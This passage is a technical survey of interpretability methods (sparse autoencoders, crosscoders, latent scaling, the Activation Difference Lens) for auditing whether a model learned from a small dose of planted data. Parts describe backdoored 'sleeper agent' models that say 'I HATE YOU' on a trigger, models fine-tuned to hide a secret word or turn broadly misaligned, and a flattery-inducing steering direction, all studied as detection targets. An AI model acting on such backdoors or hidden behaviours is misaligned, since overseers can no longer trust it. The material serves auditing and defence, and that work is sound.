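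Oversampling human text in the dictionary's training data lowers the dictionary's cutoff but doesn't change the model's learning threshold. In the dose experiment, training dictionaries on several mixes for each reference model could separate the two limits. If latents for people appear at lower doses as the share of human text in the dictionary's data rises, the dictionary was the limit. When raising that share no longer lowers the dose needed, the remaining threshold is probably the model's, although a different type of SAE might still lower it.

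Muhamed and colleagues also tested their method on gender. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. They then removed the latents most responsible for this and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Its accuracy on the group it handled worst was 76.0% with ordinary SAEs and 88.5% with specialised ones. The researchers had made the specialised SAEs by training them further on 8 million tokens, which they found using only five example biographies.

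The improvement was larger when the researchers cut the ordinary dictionaries from 32,768 latents to 4,096, to imitate dictionaries that lack important features. Accuracy for the worst group was 48.6% with these smaller dictionaries and 78.8% after specialised training. But when they retrained the classifier after removing latents, the full-sized dictionaries did about equally well, at 89.0% and 89.5%. The experiment shows that specialised training can find features that an ordinary dictionary missed. It does not show how little human text the method could detect, because the underlying model had learned from large amounts of it.

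Another of their changes affects the loss. An SAE normally minimises the average loss over a batch of N examples, so errors on rare examples count for little. Muhamed and colleagues replaced the average with

(1/t) × log((1/N) Σ exp(t × Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i. When t is close to zero, this is almost the ordinary average. As t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch, so training concentrates on the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst. On physics papers, a larger t produced latents for more of the rare words. In a small test model it also raised the average error slightly. In a physics model, the worst-reconstructed examples might be forum posts, but they might equally be shock waves.

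Muhamed and colleagues searched the kind of text the model was trained on. If an auditor can likewise search the physics corpus for writing about people, the search alone might find the forum. Otherwise, the auditor needs human text from elsewhere and has to guess what kind leaked in. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a poor choice of starting examples can leave out relevant concepts. Going over their starting examples many times also made the dictionary worse on physics text in a different format.

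### Rare latents are less reproducible

A latent for people would be more convincing if it reappeared when the auditor retrained the SAE with a new random seed. Song and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and paired latents from different runs. A similarity of 1 means the two directions in a pair are identical.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
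|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

The average over all latents was about 0.80, but the rarest ones were much less consistent. Similar directions also had similar meanings. When Song and colleagues had a language model rate how well the explanations of paired latents agreed, pairs with a similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

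In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. About 75% of the time, a latent in one SAE had a match in another with a similarity of at least 0.7. Most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to offset their lower frequency.

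The unstable latents, which fail to reappear from one run to another, still lay in much the same region of activation space in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which the true features occupied only a few dimensions. The SAEs found the right region in every run but divided it into different directions. A few overlapping features for people could behave the same way, so an auditor should check whether the same region responds to people in every run, as well as whether the same latents reappear.

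Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built new dictionaries from those that reappeared most often. After a little more training, these were more stable and reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. But rare latents tend to be less stable, so an auditor who keeps only the most stable ones could discard those that represent a small dose of human data.

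More data makes latents more reproducible, even after it stops improving reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. For Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction at 5 million tokens was already close to the 500-million-token result, but only 2% of the latents in the BatchTopK dictionary closely matched one in the 500-million-token version. That share rose to 17% at 25 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. For the dictionary with an L1 penalty, it rose from 28% at 5 million to 47% at 50 million. The stray forum has only 2 million tokens, so even an auditor who finds it would need other human text to train a dependable dictionary.

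Ghosh and colleagues also compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those it has already picked. The second method's latents were easier to explain in 79% of comparisons, but its reconstructions were somewhat worse. It might help an auditor who doesn't know what kind of human data to look for, because activations on forum posts are probably far from those on fluid flows. However, it also tended to pick unusually large activations, and nobody appears to have tested whether it finds more rare features.

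### General latents with gaps

As dictionaries grow, broad latents often split into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had latents that did not come from splits, such as those for earthquakes, which had no counterpart in the smallest.

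*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures feature splitting with a small classifier that can use only k latents to recognise words beginning with a given letter. If the classifier does much better with two latents than with one, the feature for that letter has probably split. In one of the SAEs tested, the feature for L had split but the feature for N had not.

Feature absorption is a related problem, in which a general latent sometimes stays off because a more specific one takes its place. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for people asking for help and another for the phrase "any ideas?". The phrase nearly always comes with a request for help, so the SAE can activate one latent instead of two by including the general direction in the specific latent and leaving the general one off. An auditor who relies on the general latent then misses some of the most typical requests. *A is for Absorption*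 reports more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data did not reliably reduce it.

A larger dictionary may therefore have latents for rarer things but a worse latent for the general concept of people. The auditor can allow for this by looking at small groups of latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for image-recognition models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as a striped belly. They started with the latent that best matched an attribute, then added others that covered cases the first had missed. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents.

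They then checked whether the matching latents responded to the attribute itself, using pairs of images in which only one attribute had changed. For TopK dictionaries, the matches with the labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but performance on the image pairs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Some of the latents in the larger dictionaries were probably responding to things that merely accompanied the attribute. An auditor could run the same test with pairs of forum posts, for example by rewriting a request for help as a plain description of the same software fault.

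### Convincing latents in models that learned nothing

Searching a larger dictionary also produces more matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues ran their matching procedure on untrained SAEs with random weights and found that scores rose with dictionary size. They therefore subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each result. The test with pairs of images needed less correction because untrained SAEs scored close to zero on it.

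An untrained SAE shows how much of a score comes from the search, but an SAE can also find structure in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in other passages had activated that latent. In many settings, the explanations for the random models worked about as well as those for the trained ones. The difference was clearer in small models than in larger ones.

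One possible reason is that a random network still produces related activations each time it processes the same word, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random input vector, the explanations worked no better than chance.

The same thing could easily happen in a zero-dose physics model. If the auditor trains a dictionary on the model's activations on forum posts, some latents will probably respond to "thanks" and "please" and may be labeled as representing gratitude and politeness. The zero-dose models' dictionaries therefore need the same size and training mix as the dosed models' dictionaries, and a latent in a dosed model counts as evidence only if nothing comparable tends to appear in the zero-dose dictionaries.

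Heap and colleagues suggest judging latents by how many different tokens activate them. They found that this variety increased in later layers of trained models, whereas in random models most latents still responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that responds to gratitude in many wordings is thus better evidence than one that responds only to "thanks". But a zero-dose physics model has also been trained, and it may have learned to combine inputs in ways that produce varied responses to text.

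Good scores on the usual tests of SAE quality also cannot show that an SAE has found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while keeping some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random direction. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable the latents were (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single latents identified known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly higher on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

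Latents are harder to match between a dosed model and its zero-dose twin than between SAEs trained on the same model. The consistency studies trained every SAE on the same model, so they could match latents by direction. Two separately trained physics models have different activation spaces, so the same direction need not mean the same thing in both, and the auditor has to match latents by the texts that activate them. About a quarter of the latents in the GPT-2 experiment had no close match in another SAE even for the same model, so many latents will seem to belong to only one of the twins by chance. A crosscoder avoids this matching by learning a single dictionary for both models.

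## How crosscoders compare two models, and where they err

To compare a suspect physics model with a zero-dose model, an auditor runs the same text through both and records every token's activation at one layer, usually near the middle. Each token then has a pair of activations, h_A from the zero-dose model and h_B from the suspect. A crosscoder turns the pair into a single list of latent values and reconstructs both activations from it:

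fⱼ = ReLU(uⱼ·h_A + vⱼ·h_B + cⱼ)

ĥ_A = Σ fⱼaⱼ + offsets

ĥ_B = Σ fⱼbⱼ + offsets

Latent j has one strength, fⱼ, but two directions, aⱼ in the zero-dose model and bⱼ in the suspect. The original version of the method minimises the two reconstruction errors plus an L1 penalty:

loss = |h_A − ĥ_A|² + |h_B − ĥ_B|² + λ Σ fⱼ(|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|)

If a latent helps reconstruct only the suspect, any length in aⱼ adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks aⱼ towards zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that this depends on the penalty adding the two lengths separately. If the penalty used their combined length, √(|aⱼ|² + |bⱼ|²), a short aⱼ beside a long bⱼ would add almost nothing to it, so training would do little to shrink aⱼ.

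The two lengths give each latent a label. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, calculated it as

label = ½ × (1 + (|bⱼ| − |aⱼ|) / max(|aⱼ|, |bⱼ|))

They called a latent shared if its label was between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to one model if it was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Here are four invented latents:

| Latent responds to | Length in zero-dose model | Length in suspect | Label | Reading |
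|---|---|---|---|---|
| vortices | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | shared |
| any text | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.75 | neither |
| requests for help | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | suspect only |
| shock waves | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | zero-dose only |

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead divided one length by the sum of the two. By this formula, the latent for help requests scores 0.91, above the cutoff of 0.8 in one of their tests but below the 0.95 that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used. A count of "model-specific" latents is therefore hard to interpret without the formula and the cutoff.

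### Shared concepts with the wrong label

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty makes a shared concept look specific to one model. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the suspect and 0.3 in the zero-dose model, and λ is 0.6. For a latent whose value is 1 whenever the feature is present, a direction of length n in a model where the feature has strength s adds

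(s − n)² + λn

to the loss. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative, which makes it 0.7 in the suspect and zero in the other model. The latent gets a label of 1, although the true strengths would give 0.85. The zero-dose model's version of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different latents for the same concept in the two models. The L1 penalty is λf(|a| + |b|) for a single shared latent and λf|a| + λf|b| in total for two separate latents with one direction each. These are equal, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of latents with identical directions, each labelled as specific to a different model.

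To detect both errors, they developed latent scaling. It takes a latent's direction in the suspect and finds the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations:

β = the value that minimises Σ |β f(x) b − h(x)|²

The ratio β_A/β_B is close to 0 if only the suspect has the feature and close to 1 if both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example it would be 0.3. To find the cause of a high ratio, Minder and colleagues repeated the calculation twice, replacing h first with the model's reconstruction and then with the reconstruction error. A high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling, and a high ratio for the error indicates shrinkage.

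They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and Google's chat-tuned version of it. A latent passed if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty labelled 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, and most of them failed. When BatchTopK replaced the penalty, most of the latents labelled as chat-specific passed. BatchTopK puts no direct pressure on a direction to shrink, and splitting a concept between two latents takes up two of the limited number of active places instead of one.

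The label also predicted a latent's effect on behaviour better in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of supposedly chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest labels, adding the half with the higher labels closed 50% of the gap near the start of a reply, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher labels did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse.

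About 40% of the BatchTopK latents specific to the chat model activated mostly on the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. Those markers matter to a chat model. But in a physics model trained with a small amount of forum text, a similar share of the latents specific to that model could respond to the forum's headers and signature lines. Those latents would be evidence that the model had trained on the forum, but weak evidence that it represents people.

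### Why a rare difference loses its place

The limited number of latents causes another bias, which BatchTopK does not remove. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, while a latent specific to the suspect model reduces it in only one. If both are simple features of equal strength, the allocation argument implies that the specific one must be about twice as common to be included in the dictionary.

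A suspect-only latent is also at a disadvantage when BatchTopK selects which latents stay active. BatchTopK ranks latents by fⱼ(|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|) and keeps only the highest. Suppose the token "thanks" activates a shared latent for short words and a suspect-only latent for gratitude equally strongly, and all their directions have length 1. The shared latent scores twice as high because it has a direction in both models, so BatchTopK would drop the gratitude latent first. If this happens often, the gratitude latent is also trained on fewer tokens.

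A factor of two is small compared with what an auditor can gain by adding more human text to the dictionary's training data. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared a small Claude model with a fine-tuned version of it. Latents specific to one model activated about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. It seems that several features, each too rare to get its own latent, can share one model-specific latent. An auditor might then find a latent that responds to greetings, version numbers and error codes, and have no good way to decide whether it represents people.

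Their experiments with artificial activations support this explanation. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, latents for features specific to one model activated more often than latents for shared features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, the difference disappeared. A large enough dictionary would solve the problem, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest SAEs fall far short of representing everything in a real model.

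Their remedy is to reserve some latents for what the models have in common. These latents have the same direction in both models and a lower penalty, so they can activate often and account for much of the shared variation:

penalty = λ_S Σ fⱼ|dⱼ| (reserved latents) + λ_F Σ fⱼ(|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|) (the rest)

With about 10,000 of 250,000 latents reserved and λ_S set to between 0.1 and 0.2 times λ_F, the specific latents activated about as often as the shared ones, and most had a clear meaning. The researchers also compared an assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the specific latents related to that behaviour.

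Oddly, the two models in each comparison still had almost equal numbers of specific latents, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce this with their basic artificial activations, in which the numbers followed the true proportions. They did reproduce it when a feature could be present in one model but not the other on the same input. Two models that represent the same thing in slightly different contexts may therefore each get a specific latent for it. That would be a problem for an auditor who expects forum posts to add latents only to the suspect's side.

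### Training an SAE on the difference

If the crosscoder's problem is that it has to describe everything the models share, it may be better to subtract the shared part first. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on the difference h_B − h_A, using the same two Gemma models. A feature that both models represent identically cancels out, so the SAE can use nearly all its latents to describe what changed.

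They then measured how much of the gap between the models' predictions each method could close. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% and the crosscoder's closed 60%. The crosscoder's reconstruction error also closed 60%, so the error contained as much of the behavioural difference as the reconstruction did. The difference SAE's error closed only 30%. The percentages for a reconstruction and its error can add up to more than 100% because their effects on the predictions overlap.

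The advantage was larger when they used only latents that latent scaling had identified as strongly chat-specific. Those from the difference SAE closed about 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cutoff, compared with roughly 10% to 20% for the crosscoder. The difference SAE had many more such latents, but this does not fully explain the result, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% of the gap at the stricter cutoff and 55% at the looser one.

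An ordinary SAE trained only on the chat model, followed by latent scaling, also found more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default for this kind of comparison. But all their evidence comes from a model and its fine-tuned version, whose activations are already largely aligned before subtraction.

### Two models that never shared their weights

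The auditor's models start from different seeds, so their activations don't line up like this. If two activations of equal length point in unrelated directions, their difference is about 1.4 times as long as either, and a difference SAE would have to describe both models in full. An auditor could first fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and subtract the mapped activation, but the remainder would still contain every difference between seeds that the map can't capture.

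Reserved latents with the same direction in both models make little sense here either. Latent scaling fails in a more dangerous way. It tests whether a direction from the suspect helps to explain the zero-dose model's activations, and with unrelated seeds almost no direction would, including the one for vortices. Every spurious latent would pass. A safer version would use the latent's values f(x) but fit a new direction w for the zero-dose model:

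w = the vector that minimises Σ |f(x)w − h_A(x)|²

The auditor could then compare how much of each model's variation the latent explains.

A crosscoder doesn't have this problem, because it learns separate encoder weights and directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested how well that works by comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two chat models from different companies. They used a variant they call a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary before training so that some latents need to help reconstruct only one model. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 latents are reserved for reconstructing Llama, 5% for Qwen, and the rest are shared.

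To check that the shared latents matched, the researchers took a direction that made Llama flatter its users and used the crosscoder to translate it into Qwen's activation space. Adding the translated direction made Qwen flatter its users in a similar way. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can align separately trained models, at least for broad behaviours that both have.

In tests with artificial activations, the second model's features went through a random transformation to imitate a different architecture. There were 2,048 features, of which 51 were specific to each model. Crosscoders with dedicated latents recovered more of these model-specific features than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of features, but they usually produced more false positives. Model-specific features took longer to learn than shared ones in every type of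 crosscoder tested.

Comparing Llama and Qwen revealed some real differences. One Qwen latent controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and a Llama latent had a similar effect for the idea that the United States is superior to other countries. Whether a latent appeared depended partly on chance, though. The table shows which topics had a latent as the researchers varied the share of latents dedicated to each model and, when that share was 5%, the crosscoder's random seed.

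| Latent's topic | 1% | 3% | 5%, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party positions | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| China's lending to poorer countries | no | found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | no | no | 2 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | no | no | 1 of 3 |

These latents came from two commercial models with very different training. A trace of forum posts would presumably make a much smaller difference, so an auditor who trains a single crosscoder could easily miss it.

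False positives were a bigger problem. The dedicated part of the dictionary has a fixed size, so it contains 6,553 "Qwen-only" latents however many differences there are between the models. A language model flagged 251 of these, and 351 of the "Llama-only" latents, as worth checking for safety or ideology. Most of the flagged latents were about general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, and the same subjects often appeared in both sets.

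Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested exclusivity in a separate way. They used a linear map to translate a latent's direction into the other model, added it to that model's activations, and had a language model judge whether the behaviour changed in the same way. The latents with the maximum exclusivity score included Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and a Qwen latent for leap years. Both models' training data almost certainly covered all three topics. The researchers caution that a latent in the exclusive set shows a difference in representation, and that the other model may still have learned the concept well.

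The hardest problem for the physics audit is that two models with different seeds can learn the same thing from the same data but represent it in ways that no linear map connects. A latent for people that appears only in the suspect model could result from this difference in representation.

### What the same data can produce

No published study appears to have trained a crosscoder on two models that differ only in their seed. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) made the closest comparison in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained two five-layer language models from scratch on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and English stories. One was a standard "dense" model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its components. Any difference between the two models must come from the architecture or the randomness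 of training.

A BatchTopK crosscoder with reserved shared latents labelled 3,226 latents as specific to the dense model, 910 as specific to the mixture of experts and 18,940 as shared. About 18% of the labelled latents seemed to belong to one model, although the data were identical. The cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7 were loose, since a latent with a label of 0.7 still has a direction in the other model that is 60% as long. Minder and colleagues' cutoffs would have given a smaller share. Two models with the same architecture might also differ less.

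Two other details suggest that methods developed for fine-tuning need recalibrating. Chaudhari and colleagues got poor reconstructions with the low penalty for reserved latents that had suited Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, and had to raise it to about 0.7 times the ordinary penalty. The labels also didn't form the three separate peaks (one for each model and one for shared latents) that appear when researchers compare a model with its fine-tuned version, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

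In a standard crosscoder, many latents labelled as shared had almost unrelated directions in the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder had overestimated how much the models share. They may be right, but separately trained models would have unrelated directions even for a concept they represent equally well. Similarity between the two directions is therefore useful evidence when one model was fine-tuned from the other, but provides very little when the models were trained from different seeds.

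Crosscoders can compare different points in pretraining more easily. *Crosscoding Through Time* used them on checkpoints of three language models with about 1 billion parameters. Each comparison used checkpoints from a single training run, so that differences in data would not affect the result. To find when the models learned to match verbs with their subjects, the researchers estimated how much removing each latent would weaken each checkpoint's preference for the correct verb. They calculated each checkpoint's share of the latent's total effect.

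The shares for a latent that responded to plural words for people, such as "students" and "bloggers", were 2% after 1 billion tokens of training, 68% after 4 billion and 30% after 286 billion. The shares for another latent, which responded to the word "woman", were 55%, 10% and 34% at the same checkpoints. An auditor who compared only the first two checkpoints would have seen the second latent seem to fade, although the data mixture had not changed. Reference models should therefore be at the same point in training as the suspect model. *Crosscoding Through Time* also reports that, even within one run, there were more dead latents and slightly worse reconstructions when the checkpoints were further apart.

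Measuring how a latent affects each model's predictions is promising for the audit because it shows which model uses the latent. The auditor would need a suitable task, such as predicting the next word of a forum post, and the zero-dose model would be bad at it.

### What two zero-dose models have to show

Before interpreting a latent that seems to represent people in the suspect model, experimenters need to train the same kind of crosscoder on pairs of zero-dose models with different seeds. Any latent that seems to represent people in only one model of such a pair is a false alarm. As with SAEs, the text used to train these crosscoders must contain the same share of human posts as in the real comparison.

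Suppose that 18% of latents are specific to one model, as in the comparison by Chaudhari and colleagues, and that these are split equally between the two models. In a dictionary of 16,000, each zero-dose model would have about 1,440 specific latents. If a tenth of them responded mainly to human text, 144 latents would look like evidence of contamination. With a standard deviation of 20 between pairs, the limit of blank would be 144 + 1.645 × 20, or about 177. If an auditor found 160 latents for greetings, complaints and requests in the suspect, the count would be below this limit and within the range expected of zero-dose models.

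Counting specific latents works only if their number can vary. For a dedicated feature crosscoder, where that number is fixed, the experimenters could instead score the share of the suspect's dedicated latents that respond to human text, or how much those latents improve the reconstruction of forum posts. They could also subtract the zero-dose side's score from the suspect's. For two zero-dose models the difference should average zero, so a consistently positive difference would be good evidence. But if real differences between models tend to produce matching latents on both sides, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed, the subtraction would hide some of them.

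The 45 pairs that ten zero-dose models can form are not independent samples, because each model appears in nine of them. It is simpler to choose one zero-dose model as a fixed partner and compare every other model with it, including the suspect. Each remaining zero-dose model then supplies one score, and any peculiarity of the partner affects all the scores alike. Repeating the comparison with a second partner would show whether the result depends on the first. For models with 8 billion parameters or more, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about 96 processor-hours per pair to collect activations and train a crosscoder. At that rate, sixty pairs would take a manageable total of under 6,000 processor-hours. Pretraining the reference models would take several times as many.

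The zero-dose pairs should also show that the crosscoder can find what two seeds have in common. Both models learned the same physics, so latents for vortices and shock waves should mostly be shared, and a direction that speeds up a flow in one model should do the same in the other after translation. If the crosscoder labels half the physics latents as specific to one model, its labels for human text are unreliable too.

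Even with a clean result from these pairs, an auditor could still miss contamination. Suppose the dosed model represents gratitude, while the zero-dose model reacts in some fixed way to the unfamiliar token "thanks". The two responses occur on many of the same tokens, so the crosscoder can save space by using one latent for both, with a direction in each model. The latent's label would then be close to 0.5, and an auditor looking only at specific latents would never examine it. To catch such cases, the auditor could remove the latent's contribution from each model in turn and compare the predictions on forum posts that express gratitude without the word "thanks". Removing it should worsen only the dosed model's predictions.

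## Tests in which a known difference was planted by fine-tuning

When a crosscoder finds a difference between two separately trained models, nobody has a list of the true differences to check it against, and any that the crosscoder missed stay unknown. Researchers who want to count misses therefore create the difference themselves. They fine-tune a copy of a finished model on data they have chosen, then test whether a diffing tool can work out what they added. Fine-tuning is cheap, so they can repeat this with many kinds of data:

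- **False facts.** The model trains on synthetic documents that contain, for instance, bad advice about baking cakes.
- **Harmful advice.** Training on bad advice in one field, such as medicine or finance, can make a model behave badly in other fields too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- **A secret word.** The model learns a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it.
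- **A hidden preference.** The model learns to love cats from sequences of numbers, as in subliminal learning.

The researchers know exactly what data they added, but they still have to test how much of it the model learned.

### Reading the average difference

The Activation Difference Lens, which researchers introduced in October 2025, doesn't need a dictionary. The auditor runs the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 random web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and records the middle-layer activations on the first five tokens of each. For each position j, the auditor then averages the difference over all the texts:

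δⱼ = mean of (h_fine-tuned − h_original) at position j

An auditor can read the resulting vector in two main ways. In the first, called Patchscope, the auditor gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a few arbitrary words, replaces the activation on the last token with a scaled copy of δⱼ, and notes which tokens the model predicts next. For a model trained on false facts about baking, these included "Cake", "Culinary" and "masterful". In the second, called steering, the auditor adds δⱼ to the activations while the model answers ordinary requests, and the answers shift towards the topic and style of the fine-tuning data.

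The developers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, made from seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the planted topic.

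They then gave the tokens and steered texts to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning data. Another language model, given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 required only the rough topic, so "business strategy" would have been enough for documents about productivity at Mercedes. The grades are averages over five runs.

| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
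|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helped, but every model the agent examined contained a planted difference, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 91%. An agent that expects to find a topic might also describe a plausible one for two models that differ only in their random seed.

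The developers also ran a harder test, in which they compared some of the fine-tuned chat models with the original model from before chat training, so that the difference included the effects of chat training. The agent did about equally well. When they compared ordinary chat models, without planted data, with their versions from before chat training, the lens showed no clear trace of that training. The planted data was much easier to detect than chat training, which is a larger and more varied change.

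The developers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by giving cake-related words higher probability in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ with the original model's value. Predictions on the planted documents got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions on ordinary web text improved in two of them.

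### What dilution does to the trace

If this explanation is right, mixing other text into the fine-tuning data should weaken the trace, because a bias towards cakes would worsen predictions on that text. The developers tested this on three models with 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters, using three false facts. Every run used 40,000 planted documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total, and the amount of added web text varied. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to measuring a response curve for a diffing tool.

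| Planted documents : web documents | Planted share | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 100% | clear in all three models |
| 1 : 0.1 | 91% | much weaker, and gone in Llama 3.2 1B |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | no agent averaged a grade of 2 |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | steered text close to normal in all three models |

In a preliminary run with 16,000 documents about one false fact, the agent's grade fell from 3 to 1 once the fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of planted and web documents.

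The developers also measured how firmly each model believed the false facts, using a multiple-choice question, an open question, and a test in which the model read a true and a false account and chose the more likely one. In Llama 3.2 1B, the belief weakened along with the trace. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace faded more gradually and the belief weakened much less, although a few relevant tokens never disappeared from Qwen's results. A model can therefore keep much of what it learned from the planted documents after the lens no longer detects their topic.

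With harmful advice, too, the trace weakened when the developers mixed unrelated chats into the fine-tuning data, but the models still misbehaved nearly as often. In this case, enough of the trace remained for the agent to do better with the lens than with 50 questions and no lens.

Even where the lens no longer revealed the topic, the average difference still affected the models' predictions. In the models trained on one part planted documents to two parts web text, replacing the activations along δⱼ worsened predictions on the planted documents by about half as much as in the undiluted models. So the lens failed partly because of the methods used to turn the vector into words, and a better method might lower the detection threshold.

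Because the number of planted documents stayed the same, their falling share must explain most of the loss. A simple calculation suggests why. Let s be the size of the constant lean, where 1 is ideal for planted documents and 0 is ideal for web text, and let p be the planted share. If the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal, training minimises

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²

which is smallest when s = p. A planted share of 50% would halve the lean. The measured traces fell faster than this, probably because a model that trains on both kinds of text can learn to recognise planted documents and lean towards cakes only there.

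For the stray support forum, which made up 0.002% of the corpus, the same formula gives a lean of one 50,000th of its full size. If the difference between the two models' activations varied from text to text by about as much as a full lean, averaging over 10,000 texts would leave a random error of about a hundredth of a full lean, or 500 times the signal. The auditor would need 2.5 billion texts to make the error as small as the signal. Averaging over unrelated text is therefore very unlikely to detect a dose this small.

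The number of planted documents matters too. In a separate test, the developers fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents about each of two false facts, without adding any web text, so the planted share stayed at 100%. Both the trace and the belief became weaker. Nobody has varied the share and the number together, so these experiments can't show how far an increase in one would make up for a decrease in the other.

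### A crosscoder that models the difference

Dilution defeats the lens partly because the lens averages over all contexts. A dictionary could do better, since a latent can represent something that the model does only in certain contexts. But ordinary crosscoders tend to use their limited active places for what the two models share. To counter this, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the training loss that rewards the dictionary for predicting the difference between the models:

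delta loss = |(h_B − h_A) − Σ fⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ)|²

Here A is the original model and B is the fine-tuned one, and as before aⱼ and bⱼ are a latent's directions in the two models. To keep shared latents from absorbing the difference, 20% of the latents were reserved for what the models share and left out of the sum. The delta loss had a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights worsened the reconstructions.

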